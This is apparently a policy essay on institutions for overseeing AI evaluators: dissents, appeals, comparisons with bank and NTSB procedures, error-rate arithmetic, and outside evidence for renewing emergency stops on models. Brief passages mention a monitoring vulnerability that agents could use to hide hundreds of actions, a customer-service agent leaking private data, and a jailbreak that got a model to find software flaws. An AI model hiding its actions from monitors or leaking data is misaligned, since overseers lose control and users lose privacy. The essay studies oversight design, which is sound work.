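Suppose a further test could establish who is right. If the dissenter is right, the regulator holds the model back, at an expected cost of $70 million. If not, it releases the model, at an expected cost of $22.5 million. Before the test, the expected cost is about $38 million, so the test is worth paying up to $50 million for. A regulator that saw only the mean would hold the model back without knowing that the test was worth running, and one that saw only the median would release the model.

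Someone has to be responsible for responding to a recorded dissent. The developer could have ten business days to accept the dissent, reject it with reasons or pay for the test that the dissenter proposed, and the overseer could publish the response beside the original finding. The rules should also specify in advance whether the model can be released in the meantime. Otherwise, a developer could release it while still considering its reply, or a dissenter could delay the release indefinitely by repeatedly asking for another test.

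## Appeals against an evaluator's findings

In an appeal, people who did not make the finding decide whether it should stand. They can confirm it, change it or send it back for more work. A developer can also reply to any finding, including a dissent, without anyone deciding who is right.

Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI agent that handles customer complaints sent private data to strangers in 12 of 400 test runs, or 3%. The developer's policy blocks release above 2%. The developer says that faulty test software caused 8 of the 12 leaks, which would lower the rate to 1%. The developer can object in several ways, most of which are not appeals.

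### Objections that are not appeals

The easiest way for a developer to object is through a factual check before publication. The evaluator shows the developer a draft, the developer points out errors such as a software fault, and the evaluator corrects the report if it agrees. This can stop a simple mistake before it does any damage, but the evaluator still judges its own work.

A developer's check of an evaluator's findings can also become control over their publication. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. A developer with that power has little need to appeal, since it can block a finding without showing that the finding is wrong.

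Developers may also want time to repair a weakness before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included time for such repairs among the seven principles it published for outside assessors in September. However, repairing the system does not make the finding about the earlier version any less true.

In the summer pilot at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to Reuters. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. They had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. A dated update, preferably issued after somebody has tested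 the patches, is a better remedy than withdrawing the finding as out of date, which a developer in this position might well want.

After publication, the developer can publish a reply, which lets readers compare the two accounts but leaves the finding in place. It can complain about the evaluator's conduct if, for example, a tester leaked a confidential file. The tester could then lose their job even though the 3% figure was correct. The developer can also sue, but the court will mostly consider whether the evaluator broke a contract or the law, and may award damages without deciding how often the agent leaks data.

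### Designing an appeal

The developer is the obvious party to appeal, but others also have a stake in the finding. A shop that uses the developer's AI agent may lose money if the evaluator blocks an update, and the shop's customers may lose their privacy if the evaluator approves an update that leaks their data. A rival developer has an interest in seeing the model blocked even if it is safe. Anyone who drafts a right of appeal for "affected parties" has to decide which of these parties it covers.

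Reasonable grounds for an appeal include a factual error, a broken procedure, an undisclosed conflict of interest, a conclusion that the results do not support, and important new evidence. Disagreement with a judgement call should not be enough. METR, for instance, acknowledged that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on its choices of method. If two defensible methods give different answers, an appeal panel that always substituted the one it preferred would be acting as a second evaluator with less time to do the work. The panel could instead check whether the evaluator explained its choice and showed how much the result depended on it.

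The hardest part of an appeal may be finding an independent panel, because the field has only a few dozen organisations. Suppose five of them can test for data leaks. If one made the disputed finding and two work for the developer, only two remain, and one of those may be hoping for a contract with the developer. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that appeals can reproduce existing biases unless they are independent. He is writing about AI agents that do scientific research, but the warning applies equally to people. A panel could include statisticians and software engineers from outside AI evaluation, who are much easier to find and could tell whether the test software failed.

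Appeals should have deadlines because models change quickly. With ten business days to file an appeal and twenty to decide it, the process would take at most six weeks. Important new evidence should still be grounds for reopening a case later.

The panel also needs a rule for evidence that the developer kept from the evaluator. Suppose the developer refuses to hand over the logs that show the software fault, then produces them on appeal. If the panel accepts them without comment, developers will learn to hold back evidence until they know the result. If it rejects them, a false finding may stand. The panel could accept the logs, give the evaluator time to test them, charge the developer for the extra work and state publicly that the developer withheld them.

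A finding should normally stand while it is under appeal, with a label noting the appeal. Otherwise a developer could release a blocked model just by filing an appeal. An emergency stop needs a faster review with its own rules.

If the appeal succeeds, the evaluator should mark the old finding as overturned, as it would any other corrected figure. Törnberg proposes a similar system for scientific papers, in which the record separates the fact that someone published a claim from the claim's current standing, and links corrections to later work that relied on the claim.

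### Procedures for AI so far

Brundage and colleagues include procedural fairness among their principles for auditing AI companies. They say companies should get structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without gaining undue influence over the conclusions, which amounts to the factual check described above. The distinction between facts and conclusions is useful but sometimes hard to apply. If the test software crashed, the crash is a fact, but whether it makes the run meaningless is partly a judgement, which a developer could easily present as a factual correction.

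OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessments cover oversight and dispute resolution. Transluce says that under its own agreement, a disagreement about access, redactions or other working conditions goes first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, Transluce can also raise its concerns with the committee directly.

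This procedure lets an evaluator challenge the developer, which is the reverse of an appeal against a finding. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. If OpenAI thinks a conclusion is wrong, it can object when it receives an advance copy of the report, or publish a reply. That seems better than letting the committee rewrite the conclusion, because a developer's own board should not have the last word on whether its models are safe.

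The procedure could also be too slow for a short project. If Transluce asked for a set of transcripts and waited a week for an answer at each of three stages, half of its six-week pilot would be over. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers would at least learn about a delay that ended in a refusal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. These disclosures would help anyone who wanted to appeal by showing which questions the evaluator could not examine. They are less helpful for internal models, since outsiders cannot appeal against results they never hear about.

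Dhar and colleagues recommend a named team and response deadlines as part of the EvalCards procedure for challenging a developer's claims about its model. Someone who doubts a reported score fills in a form, and the team judges the challenge by criteria the developer has published in advance. If the team upholds the challenge, the developer corrects the claim or evaluates the model further.

Apparently anyone could use such a form, which makes it more open than most appeal systems. But the team that decides belongs to the developer whose claim is in dispute, so the procedure is closer to a complaints process than an appeal. An evaluator could use it as the first stage of an appeal and let an outside panel hear the cases rejected at that stage. Many disputes, such as those over a broken link or a misreported percentage, would probably be settled without the panel.

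Article 44 of the EU's AI Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies, "including on conformity certificates issued". Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private, that national authorities in the EU designate to certify certain products. Under the Act they will certify some high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification, but developers of most other high-risk systems can check their own compliance. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, and must give reasons.

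The article does not specify who may appeal, to whom or by when. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required member states to open the procedure to parties with a "legitimate interest" in the decision. The final text dropped that phrase. A developer that loses its certificate can surely appeal, but a patients' group that objects to a certificate for a medical system is in a much weaker position. Anyone may complain to a national market regulator about a suspected breach of the Act, but a complaint does not oblige the regulator to reconsider the certificate.

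The appeal has no track record for AI yet. It would also not cover a report by METR or Apollo on a general-purpose model, because neither would be acting as a notified body.

### Appeals by banks

Bank examiners are government employees who inspect banks and rate their soundness. A poor rating can raise a bank's costs and stop it from expanding. In 1994 Congress required the US banking agencies to let banks appeal against important findings. The official who hears an appeal must not report to the one who made the finding, and the agency must protect the bank from retaliation by its examiners.

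Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor, studied the agencies' records for a 2015 article in the *Washington University Law Review*. She found that banks rarely appealed and usually lost when they did. This may be because examiners are nearly always right, but the people hearing the appeals may also have deferred too much to their colleagues, and banks with good cases may have chosen not to appeal.

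A bank with a good case might not appeal because it fears retaliation. For example, if a wrong rating would cost the bank $1 million, an appeal costs $100,000 to prepare, and the bank has a 20% chance of winning, it would gain $100,000 on average by appealing. But if it also sees a 10% chance that an annoyed examiner will cause it $1.5 million of trouble over the next few years, it would expect to lose $50,000. The legal ban on retaliation makes the bank more willing to appeal only if it believes examiners will obey the ban.

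The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has repeatedly changed who hears banks' appeals. For years a committee of senior officials, drawn largely from the offices of the FDIC's board members, made the final decisions. In January 2021 the FDIC decided to replace the committee with a separate office staffed by people experienced in bank supervision. The office opened that December. In May 2022, after a change in the agency's leadership, the board abolished the office and restored the committee. In July 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC proposed bringing the office back.

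Specialists in a separate office have less reason to defend their colleagues, while board-level officials are responsible for the agency's policy and can apply it consistently. But because the agency changed designs, a bank that appealed in early 2022 could have had a different kind of judge by the summer. If an overseer of AI evaluators sets up an appeal panel, the law should fix the panel's composition and its members' terms, so that a new administration cannot replace the panel because it dislikes the results.

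Banks also have far less power over their examiners than AI developers have over evaluators, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner, whereas OpenAI can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement. Developers would therefore probably appeal more readily than banks do, and an evaluator might have more to fear from an appeal than the developer does.

### Petitions to the NTSB

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation and other transport accidents in the United States and determines their probable cause. Airlines, manufacturers and unions can take part in an investigation as "parties" and supply technical knowledge. A party, or anyone else with a direct interest in the investigation, can later petition the board to reconsider its findings.

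The petition must rest on new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. A petitioner with new evidence must explain why it was not available earlier, and one who claims an error must set out the grounds in detail. The board will not consider arguments that only repeat what it heard during the investigation.

| | FDIC appeals | NTSB petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring one? | The bank | A party, or anyone with a direct interest |
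| On what grounds? | The bank disputes an important finding | New evidence or an erroneous finding |
| Who decides? | Officials outside the examiner's chain of command | The board that adopted the report |
| What is the deadline? | 60 days to request an initial review | None |
| Does the finding stand meanwhile? | The agency can still act against the bank | Yes |

These petitions to the NTSB are requests for reconsideration rather than appeals, since the board itself decides whether it made a mistake. Courts offer little help to a petitioner who loses. In 2015 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by the father of a pilot who died in a 2006 crash. The NTSB had blamed her for the crash and rejected his petition disputing that finding. The court held that it had no power to review the report or the rejection, because neither had legal consequences of its own.

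That reasoning could leave people without a remedy in AI evaluation too. An evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous may have no legal force, but customers and insurers can act on it the same day. A hospital may also buy a model because an evaluator found it safe. The fact that an evaluator only offers an opinion is therefore a poor reason to deny an appeal.

The NTSB's lack of a deadline for petitions has advantages and drawbacks. In 2013, a group that included former accident investigators petitioned the board about its almost 13-year-old report on TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The board considered the petition for about a year and rejected it. A late correction can still save lives in aviation because an aircraft type may fly for decades, but an AI model may be obsolete within a year. AI evaluators could reasonably set a short deadline for petitions about ordinary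 errors and accept later ones only if they present new evidence about systems still in use.

### When only developers can appeal

Appeals against bank examiners' ratings are one-sided, because the ratings are confidential and a depositor who thinks one is too generous cannot appeal. An appeals system for AI evaluations that allowed only developers to appeal would have the same bias, and the effect can be large even if the appeals panel is fairly good at its job.

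Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones. It wrongly warns about 10 of the safe systems and wrongly approves 10 of the unsafe ones, so 90 of its 100 warnings are correct. Developers appeal against every warning, and the appeals panel overturns 5 of the 10 false alarms and 9 of the 90 correct warnings.

False alarms fall from 10 to 5. But the panel also overturns 9 correct warnings, so false assurances rise from 10 to 19, and total errors from 20 to 24. Of the 14 appeals that succeed, 9 should have failed, because the panel sees nine times as many correct warnings as false alarms and is only five times as likely to overturn a false alarm as a correct warning.

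Removing 5 false alarms is worth 9 additional false assurances only if a false alarm does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a false assurance. In the earlier example, a false assurance did 40 times as much harm as a false alarm.

A more careful panel would do less damage. If it overturned only 2% of correct warnings, false assurances would rise from 10 to 11.8 and total errors would fall to 16.8. Even then, appeals would reduce overall harm only if a false assurance were less than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

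The evaluator may also change its behaviour in anticipation of appeals. If each appeal takes up $100,000 of staff time and developers appeal against 80% of warnings, each warning costs an average of $80,000 to defend, while an approval costs nothing. An evaluator that is short of money and unsure whether a model warrants a warning therefore has a financial reason to approve it.

### Should users and the public be able to appeal?

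This imbalance is the reason to allow public appeals. People outside the developer bear much of the harm from false assurance and are the only ones likely to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues observe that users, insurers, investors and policymakers have little ability to scrutinise or contest the outcomes that affect them. If outsiders could appeal, an evaluator would have to defend its approvals as well as its warnings.

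If the public can challenge every favourable finding, and the panel is as accurate with these appeals as with the developers', it corrects half of the false assurances and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct approvals. The result depends heavily on how many systems are unsafe. The table compares the original 200 systems with another 200, of which only 10 are unsafe. In both groups, the evaluator wrongly assesses 10% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones.

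| Who may appeal? | 100 unsafe: false alarms | 100 unsafe: false assurances | 10 unsafe: false alarms | 10 unsafe: false assurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Developers only | 5 | 19 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Developers and the public | 14 | 14 | 26.6 | 1.4 |

When half of the 200 systems are unsafe, adding public appeals prevents 5 false assurances and creates 9 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false assurance is much worse than a false alarm. When only 10 of the 200 are unsafe, public appeals prevent an average of 0.5 false assurances and create about 17 false alarms. Developers' appeals look much better in this second group because most of the warnings are false before any appeal, and they reduce the total number of errors from 20 to 11.4.

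The table also shows that more appeals can increase the number of errors. When both sides appeal, the panel leaves 28 errors in each group, compared with 20 if nobody appeals. To reduce the total, it would have to overturn fewer than about 5.6% of correct findings. At 2%, the total would fall to 13.6. An overseer should therefore test the panel on cases with known answers before opening it to many people.

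Outsiders are also likely to know less than the developer, which knows its own system and has probably read the full report. A user may have seen only a redacted summary, so most users could say that a finding worries them but not where the evaluator went wrong. If outsiders could appeal, groups that campaign against AI might challenge every approval, and a rival of the developer might pay one of them to do so.

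These are better reasons to screen public appeals than to forbid them. An overseer could require specific evidence, such as a log of the agent leaking data or a failed attempt to reproduce the evaluator's result. Suppose this requirement let through half of the challenges to false assurances and only 5% of the challenges to correct approvals. In the group with 10 unsafe systems, public appeals would then create about 3 false alarms for each false assurance they corrected, instead of 34.

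The NTSB's "direct interest" test is another possible filter. Hugging Face, for example, would have an obvious interest in a finding that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses behind the July break-in. The test works less well for risks that everyone shares. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, no one has a more direct interest than anyone else.

A public advocate could appeal against favourable findings on behalf of the public, using confidential evaluation reports that ordinary users cannot see. Many US states have a similar office that represents consumers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. An advocate for AI could choose the few cases that deserved a panel's time. It would need protection from developers' influence, and a government that wanted faster releases might leave it without staff. People with specific evidence should therefore keep their own right to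 appeal.

### Delay, secrets, flooding and intimidation

An appeal could delay a safe product for weeks while its competitors move ahead. It could also delay a warning if developers could suspend findings by challenging them. Short deadlines limit both delays, and keeping the finding in force during the appeal prevents the delayed warning. A developer with a strong case would still lose some sales while it waited. The panel could hear its appeal early if a simple check, such as rerunning the 12 leaks with working software, might settle the matter in a day.

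Sometimes the developer will replace the model before the panel decides. The decision would then come too late to affect that release, but it could still correct the evaluator's record and prevent the same error in the next test.

Developers will also worry that an appeal would give more people access to their secrets. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking something, the risk of a leak is about 3% with six evaluators and 4.4% with three panel members added. That increase is modest, and the panel would rarely need to see everything. In the example, it needs the test logs but not the model's architecture.

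Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The same arrangement could work for an appeal panel. An outsider who appealed would receive a summary of the secret evidence, and the public advocate would argue about the details in private. This would be less fair than an open hearing, because the outsider could not answer evidence they had not seen, but fairer than no hearing.

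The danger of an appeals process being flooded is more serious than it was a few years ago, because AI can write a plausible appeal in minutes. Törnberg makes a similar point about science, where AI agents can produce claims in bulk without a matching increase in reliable scrutiny. He proposes a system of credits, which operators earn by providing adequate reviews and spend when they submit work. He also warns that credits can encourage superficial reviews and keep newcomers out.

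A refundable deposit would be simpler for appeals. The panel would return it if the appeal raised a reasonable point, even if the appeal lost, and waive it for people who could not afford it. The panel could also combine appeals about the same error and, like the NTSB, refuse repeated arguments. If 500 people challenged one finding and each appeal took 20 minutes to screen, the screening would take about 170 hours, about a month's work for one person. That workload is tolerable for a major model but far too much for every minor test.

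A large developer could use appeals to wear down a small evaluator. An organisation with ten staff cannot easily answer a 200-page filing from a company with hundreds of lawyers, and it may start to soften its warnings to avoid another appeal. The overseer could limit the length of filings, take over the defence of the finding once the evaluator has handed over its records, and make the developer pay the evaluator's reasonable costs whoever wins. This would do little harm to a developer with a good case, because the costs would be small compared with the value of a release.

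The overseer should also be careful about inferring poor work from an overturned finding. An evaluator that warns about difficult, borderline systems will lose more appeals than one that approves everything, especially if only developers can appeal. Any penalty should therefore depend on what an inspector finds in the evaluator's files.

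## Outside evidence for renewing emergency powers

Even a fast appeal can take weeks, and some findings call for action the same day. An emergency power is temporary authority to stop or restrict the training, release or use of a model before the ordinary procedure is complete. The holder of the power is whoever can give the order, such as a minister or a regulator. The evaluator whose finding prompts the order may not hold this power.

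If an emergency stop is based on an evaluator's wrong finding, every customer suffers a loss. The error may go unnoticed for as long as the stop lasts, because nobody has to recheck the finding. One remedy is to let the stop lapse unless outside evidence supports it, meaning evidence from someone other than the holder of the power and the evaluator whose finding led to the stop.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants evaluators embedded in AI companies to know which government official to call, but the government would decide separately whether to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, divides the roles in much the same way. An independent verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government for a possible emergency order, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

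This division protects against an evaluator that wants to shut things down, but less than it appears to. Leicht points out that the US government lacks the talent and expertise to oversee AI companies itself. An official who can't assess a finding will probably accept it, so the order may rest on one organisation's work even though two took part.

### Who can stop a model now

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law professor Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026). National authorities can also take AI systems off the market. If a system breaks the rules, its operator gets at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it before the authority must act. The Act requires high-risk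 systems to have a stop button or similar mechanism, but no public authority has the power to use it.

No US law creates a dedicated power to stop a running AI system. Only the president can declare a national emergency, so Senator Bernie Sanders's declaration of one over AI on 2 December had no legal effect, as Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). His bill to pause advanced AI has made no progress since September.

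Congress has other proposals. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 summarises the FRONTIER Act as giving emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a third bill, which would let the government block unsafe models. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that none of these is law and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act.

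| Law or bill | Who can order a stop? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate |
| South Korea's informatization law | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law | The responsible state agencies | After a serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident the bill defines |
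| FRONTIER Act (bill) | US Secretary of Commerce | On an imminent catastrophic risk |

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system, and none specifies who may put it back into service or on what evidence.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department used its authority over exports, which Congress did not design for stopping AI models.

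The evidence for the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the order on how the company had responded to problems with the release.

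Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But the government never published the order or any specific finding, so outsiders can't tell who was right, or even whether the order had an end date.

The department that had ordered the restrictions also decided when to end them, and it lifted them on 30 June. According to Perez, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak, and the government had validated it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

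A second evaluator could have tested the main factual dispute within days by giving the same software to Fable 5, using the jailbreak, and to several other public models without it. The government's case for continuing the stop would have been much stronger if only Fable 5 had found serious flaws, and very weak if all the models had found the same minor ones.

### The "Who Can Say No?" rules

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting an independently funded supervisor inside each leading AI company. The supervisor could stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. This authority would come from a contract at first and later from legislation.

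The supervisor could impose only a short emergency stop, and only a separate independent body could extend it. The company would have a right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, and someone would review those decisions.

The limit on extensions matters because this supervisor both evaluates the company and can stop it. If it could also renew its own order, it would be reviewing its own finding. But the limit only changes who decides on an extension. The independent body could find the supervisor's file persuasive and extend the stop without anyone having run another test. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that a rulebook must settle what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. The rulebook should also require new evidence for an extension.

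Under the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), a company would first appeal to the Secretary who gave the order. It would have 48 hours to file, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would answer within five days, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so the Secretary's decision is the only one a company could count on getting in that time.

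Reviewing decisions not to act is the most original of the three rules. If every stop leads to an inquiry and inaction never does, a cautious official will do nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Perez found a similar pattern in a database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, and in 340 of those somebody could have stopped it with means already available. Language models did most of the classification, and the real record may be somewhat better because a stop that prevented harm might never enter such a database.

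*Who Can Say No?* recommends a kind of decision review that three of its four authors work on tools for, and they declare this interest. They could benefit if AI companies had to keep the detailed decision records the paper proposes. The interest has less bearing on the limits on emergency stops, which would be useful whoever supplied the software.

### The argument for evidence from elsewhere

Acting on thin evidence makes sense when waiting could be worse. If a model may be helping criminals break into hospitals now, a regulator can't wait three weeks for a second team to test it. But that team could have finished by the end of the three weeks, so urgency no longer explains why the evidence is thin.

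Someone other than the holder of the power should gather more evidence during that time, because people tend to defend their own decisions. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students chose which division of a company should get research money. When the division they chose did badly, they gave it more money in the next round than did students who had inherited the same failure from someone else. A minister who has switched off a product used by millions has a stronger motive than a student to believe that the decision was right. The evaluator that raised the alarm also has a reputation to protect.

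The case for getting new evidence from someone else therefore depends on both premises, that the original evidence is weak and that the holder of the emergency powers is not impartial. A new person could simply review the original evidence if it were strong, and an impartial holder could collect the missing evidence without help.

The holder of an emergency power won't always want to continue a stop. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China may be eager to end one, and a supervisor may want to keep the company's goodwill. Outside evidence also helps in these cases, provided the holder must publish it when lifting a stop early as well as when renewing one.

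### How much a second finding adds

Suppose 5% of models like the one in question are dangerous, and an evaluator's finding is ten times likelier if the danger is real. Its test might raise an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 8% of safe ones, for instance. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by ten:

(0.05 / 0.95) × 10 = 0.526

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.526 / 1.526, or 34%.

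The probability stays at 34% if the evaluator presents the same finding again when the stop comes up for renewal. It also stays at 34% if ten officials read the report and agree with it, because they would have read the same report whether or not the alarm was false. A fully independent finding of equal strength multiplies the odds by ten again, to 5.26, a probability of 84%. If the independent test raises no alarm, the odds fall to 0.526 × 0.20 / 0.92, a probability of about 10%.

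Whether these changes matter depends on the costs. If keeping a safe model off until the next review costs $300 million, and leaving a dangerous one in use costs $1 billion, a stop is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 300/1,300, or 23%. At that threshold, the first finding justifies the stop, and an independent test justifies extending it if the test raises an alarm or ending it if the test finds nothing.

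Two evaluators who share logs, test software or an AI scorer are not fully independent. The table assumes that the second test has some chance of simply repeating the first result, right or wrong, and is otherwise independent.

| Chance that the second test only repeats the first | How much likelier the second alarm is if the danger is real | Probability of danger after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
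| 0% | 10 times | 84% |
| 10% | 4.8 times | 72% |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 59% |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 47% |
| 100% | No likelier | 34% |

Even a 10% chance that the second test repeats the first test's mistake removes about half the value of the second alarm. An independent test would wrongly raise an alarm about a safe model only 8% of the time, but that chance of repetition raises the rate to 17%.

Shared sources have misled governments before. The US claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic believed that the government's concern came from a single report of a jailbreak. If so, a second agency would have added a lot by looking for its own jailbreak, but nothing by reading the same report. A dissent from the first team can suggest what to test, but it does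 not count as outside evidence because it rests on the same evidence.

If no new evidence arrives, the probability stays at 34%, because a lack of evidence would lower it only if someone competent had looked. That is still above the 23% threshold, so on these figures a regulator that cared only about expected losses would continue the stop. A rule that ends stops for lack of evidence therefore needs another justification, such as making the holder more likely to get the test done.

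### What has happened to emergency limits elsewhere

Emergency laws usually set a time limit, after which someone must decide whether to renew the powers, but they usually don't require that decision to rest on particular kinds of evidence.

| | When does it expire? | Who can renew it? | What does renewal require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | After one year | The president | A published notice |
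| UK Civil Contingencies Act | After 30 days at most | Ministers, by making new regulations | Parliament's approval within seven days of seeing them |
| WHO temporary recommendations | After three months | WHO's director-general | The views of an expert committee |
| Bruce Ackerman's proposal | After one or two weeks, then about every two months | The legislature | Larger and larger majorities |

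The US law of 1976 was meant to end emergencies that had continued for decades. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 46 years later. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but it ignored this duty for most of the law's history. Since 1985 it has needed the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, to end one. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Many long-running emergencies underpin sanctions that Congress supports, so renewal isn't always abuse. Even so, a yearly deadline does little to limit an emergency if the person who declared it can renew it by signing a notice.

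The UK law of 2004 is much stricter, but ministers did not use it in its first two decades. When Covid-19 arrived, they relied on an older public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. The House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the new Act's temporary powers. It kept them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Members could only keep or end the powers as a package, which made ending them a drastic step.

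The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to requiring outside evidence. When its director-general declares an international health emergency, he issues temporary recommendations to governments, and he must consult an emergency committee of outside experts before extending them. He chooses the members and need not follow their advice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine members opposed it and only six supported it. Expert advice has not kept emergencies short, either. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and was still extending its recommendations in 2025, although under its regulations they should have ended by the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Polio was still spreading, so the experts may have been right to support the extensions.

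During the 2009 flu pandemic, WHO kept the names of the committee's members secret to shield them from pressure. Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the members, and nobody outside WHO could check. An AI overseer should publish the names and interests of anyone who supplies renewal evidence, even if the evidence has to stay secret.

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2004 letting a government act alone in an emergency for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new US Senate, so under these rules they could renew a stop on an AI model once on their own but would need Republican votes to renew it again.

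Requiring rising majorities would make a permanent emergency very difficult without broad agreement. But votes measure political support, and 41 senators with close ties to AI companies could end a stop on a dangerous model. Rising majorities would work better as a second safeguard, after an outside test, than as a substitute for that test.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a majority vote in parliament to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60% for later extensions. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under another law, which let a minister extend it every month for two years without a vote in parliament. The British government also avoided the emergency law with the strictest conditions. Governments will usually pick the power with the fewest conditions, and US officials have several to choose from in AI.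 They used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials only asked it to. Leicht calls this government by phone call. A renewal rule would therefore have to cover any official order that takes a model out of use, whatever law it relies on, and officials would have to publish informal requests.

### Hard cases

A government may say its evidence is too secret to show anyone. Often the secret is how it learned of a weakness, and a second evaluator doesn't need to know that. In the June case, the evaluator would have needed the jailbreak and access to the model, but not the name of whoever reported it. Intelligence about people, such as an intercepted message in which a terrorist group discusses using a model, is harder to verify. Testing the model can show whether it would help the group, but not whether the message is real. Another agency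 with its own sources might be able to confirm that, and a panel with security clearance could check that the sources are separate. The public would learn only that the panel had made this check, which is unsatisfying but better than relying on the government's word.

Sometimes no second evaluator has the access to check a finding immediately. This would happen, for example, if METR's work inside Anthropic led to a stop. The overseer could name a reserve evaluator for each kind of risk in advance and make the developer preserve an exact copy of the stopped model. A 14-day stop might also be too short, since it contains ten business days and an independent evaluation often needs 20, according to SecureBio's voluntary standard. The reserve evaluator might need less time because it would be checking one specific finding, but 30 days would be a safer first limit if that finding is complicated.

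If a stop lapses whenever outside evidence is missing, a developer could get its model back by refusing to give the second evaluator access. The stop's time limit should therefore pause while the developer withholds access, but keep running if the government obstructs the evaluator.

A stopped model causes no incidents whether it is safe or dangerous. The lack of incidents therefore doesn't prove that the stop was necessary, as the holder of the emergency power may claim, or that there was never any danger, as the developer may claim. New evidence has to come from testing the preserved copy in a closed environment or from reopening access in stages.

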